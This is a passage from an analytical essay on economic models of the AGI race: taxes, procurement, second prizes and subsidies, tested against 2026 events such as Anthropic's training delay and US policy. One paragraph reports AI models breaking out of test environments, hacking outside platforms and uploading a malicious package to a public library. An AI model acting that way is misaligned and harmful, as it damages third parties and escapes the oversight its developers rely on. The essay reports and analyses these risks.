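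The money itself would probably speed up the race, because payments for each phase of research lower a team's costs whether or not it succeeds. If the payments cut team 1's unit cost by a fifth, to 0.04, its coefficient would rise to 8 and its chance of AGI to 32%. The argument for procurement therefore depends almost entirely on the safety conditions and on who receives the money.

Naudé and Dimitri ultimately wanted a coalition of governments, such as the EU, to lead AGI development, and they accepted that this amounted to nationalisation. They described AGI as a "single best effort" public good, meaning that one country or coalition can supply it through deliberate effort and every country then benefits. Public control could also reduce misuse and stop a private monopoly from taking all the profits.

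This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They expect a race because the first AGI would give its owner a dominant position, whereas a public good benefits everyone once it exists. AGI could do both only if its owner chose to share it. A government might be more willing to share it than a company, but it might also use AGI against its rivals or its own citizens, so nationalisation would leave much of the political problem unsolved.

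### The 2021 model of ethical procurement

In *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2021) added the equations that the procurement proposal had lacked. They were responding to the complaint that companies had plenty of ethical guidelines for AI but little incentive to follow them.

The model has one firm, which spends C on an AI project and earns R if it succeeds. In their main example, its chance of success is a(1 − exp(−kC)), where a is again a ceiling and k, which they call b, measures how quickly spending improves that chance. The firm invests only if akR exceeds 1, because otherwise even the first euro it spends brings back less than a euro on average. With a = 0.4, k = 2 and R = 1, akR is 0.8, so the firm doesn't invest.

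A public authority may then fund the project, with probability θ(e), which starts at zero and rises with the project's ethical level, e. Each unit of e costs the firm money. A funded firm receives p if it succeeds and a smaller amount, q, if it fails. It also keeps R and the intellectual property. The payment q is therefore guaranteed, and p − q is a bonus for success.

Under Naudé and Dimitri's rule, the firm's total spending depends on the bonus rather than on p and q separately, because the firm receives q whether or not it succeeds. In the example, the firm invests only if the bonus exceeds 0.25. With a bonus of 1.5, it spends about 0.35 and has a 20% chance of success.

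The model adds to the earlier work by letting the firm choose how much to spend on ethics. Spending more improves the firm's chance of funding, which is the kind of incentive that the 2018 proposals needed.

In the model, the chance of success depends on total spending, including spending on ethics, so a euro spent on ethics advances the technology as much as a euro spent on research. Ethics spending also makes funding more likely, so a firm maximising its expected profit would put its whole budget into ethics. Naudé and Dimitri describe a trade-off between the benefits of a higher e and its cost, but their firm never has to sacrifice technical progress for ethics, so the model leaves out the choice behind corner-cutting.

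Counting only C towards technical success would fix this. The firm would then add ethics until the better chance of funding was no longer worth the extra cost. The guaranteed payment would also matter, because a firm with more to gain from a contract has more reason to meet the ethical requirements.

The model also does not include a race. The probability θ(e) could represent competition from other bidders, but no rival decides how much to spend, cuts corners or wins the market without public funding. That last possibility is especially important for AGI, because a public contract can influence a firm that would not invest without it, but a firm that expects a huge private reward can turn it down. Naudé and Dimitri limited the paper to narrow AI (systems built for specific tasks), so it does not show that procurement would work for AGI.

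Naudé and Dimitri gave more practical advice on verification than they had in 2018. The buyer should require documentation that an auditor can follow, and could use outside audits, rewards for finding safety flaws and "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail. It should also keep monitoring the system after buying it, because a system that learns from new data may not stay ethical. Setting the friendliness index for the tax would require similar checks.

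Naudé and Dimitri gave three examples of pre-commercial procurement involving AI: a telemedicine system for intensive care, robots that disinfect hospitals with ultraviolet light, and software that helps drivers avoid traffic jams. All three produced working products and helped the companies behind them grow. They are decent evidence that public buyers can get new technology built, but Naudé and Dimitri do not report whether ethical conditions changed the designs. In *Directing Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Diffusion* (2024), Naudé, Gries and Dimitri again used a simple theoretical model to argue that procurement can give developers a reason to follow ethical principles.

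## Later models and the actual race, 2022 to December 2026

Teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model choose how much to spend, but not how much of that spending goes to safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets teams choose both.

### Teams that divide their budget

Each team in this model buys computing power at a price r per unit and divides it between performance and safety. Buying Xp units for performance produces a performance level p = B·Xp^β, and a team's chance of winning is its share of all the teams' performance. Buying Xs units for safety produces s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ), where s is the odds that the team does not cause a disaster (s = 9 means a 90% chance). The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance improves. If no team causes a disaster, the winner receives a prize of 1 and the losers receive nothing.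 After a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each team loses d.

Jensen and colleagues' main result is that, for identical teams, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. When computing is cheaper, teams buy more of it for both purposes. If a team doubles both purchases, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, s falls by 16% if θ is 1.5 and rises by 19% if θ is 0.5.

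Their equations can also test the tax and the second prize, although they did not use them for this. If d is zero, a 50% tax on the winner has the same effect on the teams' choices as doubling the price of computing. For the second prize, suppose the losing team receives 0.4 as long as there is no disaster. With two identical teams, A = 10, B = 1 and r = 1, the chances of avoiding a disaster are:

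| Policy | θ = 1.5 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 62% |
| Computing price doubled, or 50% tax on the winner | 84% | 58% |
| Second prize of 0.4 for the loser | 88% | 69% |

Only the changes within each column matter, because the levels depend on the units used for performance. The tax helps in one case and hurts in the other. It would look better if teams feared the disaster itself (d above zero), because the tax reduces the prize without reducing that fear.

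The second prize helps in both cases by cutting each team's spending on performance by about half. In Naudé and Dimitri's equations, a second prize increases spending because a team has to invest to have a chance of winning it, whereas the prize in the table goes to the loser however little it has achieved. Such a prize would be strange for a government to offer, since it would attract teams with no intention of winning. Jensen and colleagues' model can't capture this because teams can't enter or leave.

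Jensen and colleagues also ask which team a government should subsidise. A large enough subsidy to one team can make a disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because the team's rivals can no longer compete, so it can be careful without losing the race. This is the best support in the later literature for Naudé and Dimitri's hope that a single public coalition could lead AGI development. But a small subsidy to one team can make things worse, and even a large one might fail if teams valued performance for its own sake.

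The effect of a smaller subsidy depends on who receives it. If safety gets much harder as performance improves, helping the more productive team is better than helping the weaker one, though in the example that Jensen and colleagues plot, helping neither is better still. Helping the more careful team isn't reliably good either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise a team that thinks safety is difficult than one that thinks it is trivial. If the teams differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried team is often safer, because the worried team won't cut as many corners to catch up. This complicates the case for procurement that rewards the friendliest developer, although a contract that paid for safety work directly would be different from cheap computing that a team can use as it likes.

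Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the game numerically for many parameter values, and did not prove them in general.

### More firms and smaller prizes

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and they vary the number of firms. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms put more of it into speed and the risk of doom rises. This result supports Naudé and Dimitri's preference for few competitors, through a mechanism that is not in Naudé and Dimitri's own equations.

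The same model undermines the break-even constraint. Above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In a UChicago Harris (2026) article about the paper, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, teams that expect a loss drop out because doing so avoids it. If staying out offers no protection, a tax has to be much larger to persuade a firm to leave.

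Taxes can backfire here too. Giving each firm more resources makes it safer when there are few firms, but less safe when there are many. The UChicago Harris article suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. It also favours a cautious public project, which would encourage private rivals to slow down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is more favourable to a tax. Its labs choose what share of their computing to use for making models more capable, while their safety effort is fixed. In the baseline, three labs each use 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the winner's prize falls from a half to a quarter of the industry's total value, each lab's share drops to about 8% and the chance of catastrophe to 49%. The tax would have to fall on the prize alone. A tax that took the same fraction of everything the labs own would leave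 their choices unchanged, because winning would matter just as much relative to the rest. The 75% is an assumption taken from a forecasting group's scenario, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the figures.

It is still unclear who could collect such a tax. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that windfall clauses and similar remedies need an authority with coercive power, and that none exists above states. It proposes a voluntary fund, financed from the gains of the race, to speed up safety research. It is not obvious why a race leader who expected to win would pay in.

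The proposal builds on Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which two players decide when to launch. A misaligned AGI would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the expected damage cancels out when each player compares leading with following, and it doesn't affect when they launch. In a model like this, warning the players about the danger would not slow them down, but making the damage fall more heavily on whoever caused it might.

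Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also produce too little entry, because a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments at no risk. This motive doesn't depend on whether the firm expects to break even, so a second prize would not necessarily overcome it.

Overall, the newer models provide stronger support for having fewer teams in the race than for the tax. None of them reproduces the result that only one team enters.

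### What Naudé and Dimitri thought by 2024

Naudé and Dimitri returned to the race in a 2024 book written with Thomas Gries. The summary of their chapter, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, repeats that teams' goals matter and that a second prize may matter. It also says that a government can steer the race towards a better-quality AGI, which is close to a claim that Naudé and Dimitri had removed from their abstract between 2018 and 2020.

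Naudé and Dimitri's view of the danger had softened by 2024. In their 2020 article, they warned that an unfriendly AGI could threaten humanity's existence. In *An Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2024 blog post about the book, Gries, Naudé and Dimitri (2024) wrote that most of the book's chapters show AI will neither take all our jobs nor "lead to the extinction of humanity". They thought misuse of an AGI was perhaps more likely than an AGI destroying humanity, and worried that unrealistic anxiety could lead governments to regulate AI progress "to a standstill".

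The contest model leaves safety out, so it supports neither this confidence nor the earlier alarm. If extinction were ruled out, the case for a tax on unfriendly AGI would rest on the risks of misuse and monopoly, and having only a few powerful developers is a drawback on those grounds.

### How many developers are racing

The number of contenders in late 2026 depends on which companies are counted. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses three frontier companies in its calculations. It also describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement of September 2026 signed by five large American developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip designer Nvidia. Parekh (2026), in a post on China's AI industry in the newsletter *AI*, adds DeepSeek and a group of Chinese companies known as the Six Tigers, which brings the total to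 about a dozen.

Naudé and Dimitri's guess of half a dozen has held up quite well for the American leaders. Their Proposition 1 has failed, since Anthropic and the smallest of the Tigers are clearly not exactly tied.

New companies were still joining the race eight years after the working paper, which suggests that the field wasn't simply narrowing to a single survivor. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun launched in Paris in 2026 with €890 million of initial funding to build AI that learns from the physical world and not from language alone. A snapshot of a dozen companies can't rule out such narrowing by itself, because in the running example team 2 also withdraws gradually.

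AMI Labs also illustrates a kind of entry that the model excludes by assuming that everyone knows everyone's ceiling. If team 2 thought a new approach raised its ceiling from 0.35 to 0.45, it would calculate its own coefficient as 7 and expect to beat team 1, whose coefficient is 6. Several teams can race at once if each believes it is the best.

The Chinese companies are harder to explain this way, because their disadvantage in computing is public knowledge. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. This compares only two sites, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's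 total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

In the running example, scarce chips would raise team 2's unit cost. Against a profit-seeking team 1, team 2 gives up only if its unit cost is more than 75% higher than team 1's. So the leader's profit-seeking explains some investment by trailing companies, but probably not by a company with a very large cost disadvantage.

A better explanation may be that the leaders made the followers' research cheaper. According to Parekh, Chinese developers had stayed close by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in nearby countries, and training their own models on the outputs of American ones. In Naudé and Dimitri's equations, a rival's investment can only hurt a competitor, but in the actual race every advance by an American lab also gave its Chinese rivals something to copy. Parekh reports that the US government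 and the American labs acted to restrict all three practices in November 2026, and puts the American lead at nine months, up from a previous range of three to six months.

Being nine months behind need not be hopeless, either. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a lab nine months behind two equally advanced leaders still has about a 20% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level. The formula's sensitivity to a lead was fitted to an assumed speed of racing rather than to market data, but it shows how small a chance can keep a follower in the race. The November restrictions could provide a test. If Chinese companies keep investing after losing the cheap routes, low cost was never their main reason for staying in the race.

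### Spending, and revenue before AGI

Companies in the race are spending heavily. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, 2026, the largest on record according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Without a value for the prize, sums like this aren't evidence that labs spend up to the break-even point. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions Anthropic's talk of a $30 trillion market. If winning were worth a tenth of that, $81 billion would be less than 3% of the prize. In the running example, team 1 spends 30% of the prize if it wants only to win and 10% if it is alone and wants a profit. By that standard the labs would be spending modestly, but if the prize were $300 billion, the same $81 billion would be 27% of it, close to what team 1 spends when it wants only to win.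 Some of the money will also go on serving customers, which the model leaves out.

Those customers amount to a second prize that no government had to create. Karpf wrote before the share sale that Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row. In May, CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, still described AI firms as exploring how to become profitable, so some firms probably get more of this prize than others. The prize fits Naudé and Dimitri's expectation that a lesser AI would have value, and the heavy investment fits their result that a second prize increases spending.

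Revenue from customers doesn't seem to have calmed the race the way Naudé hoped in 2019 that a government's second prize would. Customers pay for whichever model is best today, and a lab that falls behind may lose them. The revenue also arrives during the race and can fund the next model. It is unclear whether it rewards safety. CNAS notes that companies' commercial strategies could lead their customers to demand either more safety or less. To calm the race with a second prize, a government would have to pay for something the market doesn't, such as a capable system that its developer had agreed not to advance further.

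### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment projects, which aim to make AI behave as people intend. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

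If competition simply forced every lab to cut corners, we would not expect this. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model can account for it, because a leader can take some safety precautions and stay ahead, and Karpf thought in September that Anthropic was winning. Jensen and colleagues model the choice to transfer staff, which Naudé and Dimitri leave out.

Some evidence points the other way. Gangwar recalls that AI models had already broken out of their test environments and hacked outside platforms, and that one of Anthropic's models had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that first called for a slowdown, that a commercial "race to the bottom" makes AI's risks worse. But the incidents don't prove that anyone skimped on safety, since careful developers have accidents too. A delay of six weeks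 is also weak evidence of restraint unless we know how much of Anthropic's lead it used up.

Naudé and Dimitri's model does not include time, so the nearest equivalent to a delay that nobody else follows is one team investing less than it could. If team 1 in the running example invested 4 units instead of 6, team 2 would enter with 1 unit, and the chance that somebody builds an AGI would fall only from 30% to about 28%. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one of three labs cuts its research almost to nothing and the other two slow from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a commitment that rivals find credible, because in their model the rivals should respond by slowing down.

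All three models imply that the effect of restraint depends on whether other labs see it and believe it. Nobody could yet observe those labs' response to Anthropic's delay in early December.

### Taxes, contracts and limits

The US government began by reducing oversight of AI companies rather than slowing the race or making it safer. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, recount that President Trump rescinded basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies early in 2025, and that six months later the White House released an action plan titled "Winning the Race", which called for removing barriers to innovation.

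The White House accord of September 2026 changed the tone more than the incentives. Companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee, but the accord includes no penalties and no limits on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates that if such audits raised the share of computing that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With a common limit on research, the same share would bring it to about 4%.

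American chip restrictions were the strongest economic policy in use, but Naudé and Dimitri had not proposed them. They raise unit costs only for Chinese developers, much like a tax on team 2 alone. In Naudé and Dimitri's equations, this would make the leader's position more secure without changing what it builds. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that if safety is expensive, the wider gap could give the leader room for safety, while the follower might cut more corners. If safety is cheap, narrowing the gap would be better. The restrictions could therefore be good or bad for safety, depending on the parameter θ, which nobody has measured for frontier systems.

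Amodei agrees with Naudé and Dimitri that a ban won't work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But Amodei wants to limit the pace of development by law rather than change what teams earn. The law would also require risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside companies. Ortutay reports that it would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

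That is a conditional ban. It has an advantage over the 2018 tax because it applies before anyone has built an AGI, when a government can still enforce it. But it leaves the prize unchanged, so every lab would still gain by evading the rule, and somebody would have to check compliance. Regulators would also face the same measurement problem as with the friendliness index.

Karpf questions whether the industry should write its own rules, particularly when the leading company proposes them. The suspicion is reasonable, but self-interest and safety may overlap here. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, says firms may want common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A law written to relieve that pressure would restrict the leader as much as its rivals.

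Naudé and Dimitri may also have been too quick to call a full pause infeasible. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries each choose between a moratorium and a race that lowers safety from 1 to 0.85. A country that loses safely receives 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is zero, racing adds danger and gains nothing, so both countries prefer the moratorium without being forced. A larger W makes racing more attractive. Naudé and Dimitri assumed that the winner takes everything, which makes a voluntary ban look hopeless. But their second prize and tax were both meant to reduce W, and if they reduced it enough, a ban might become feasible.
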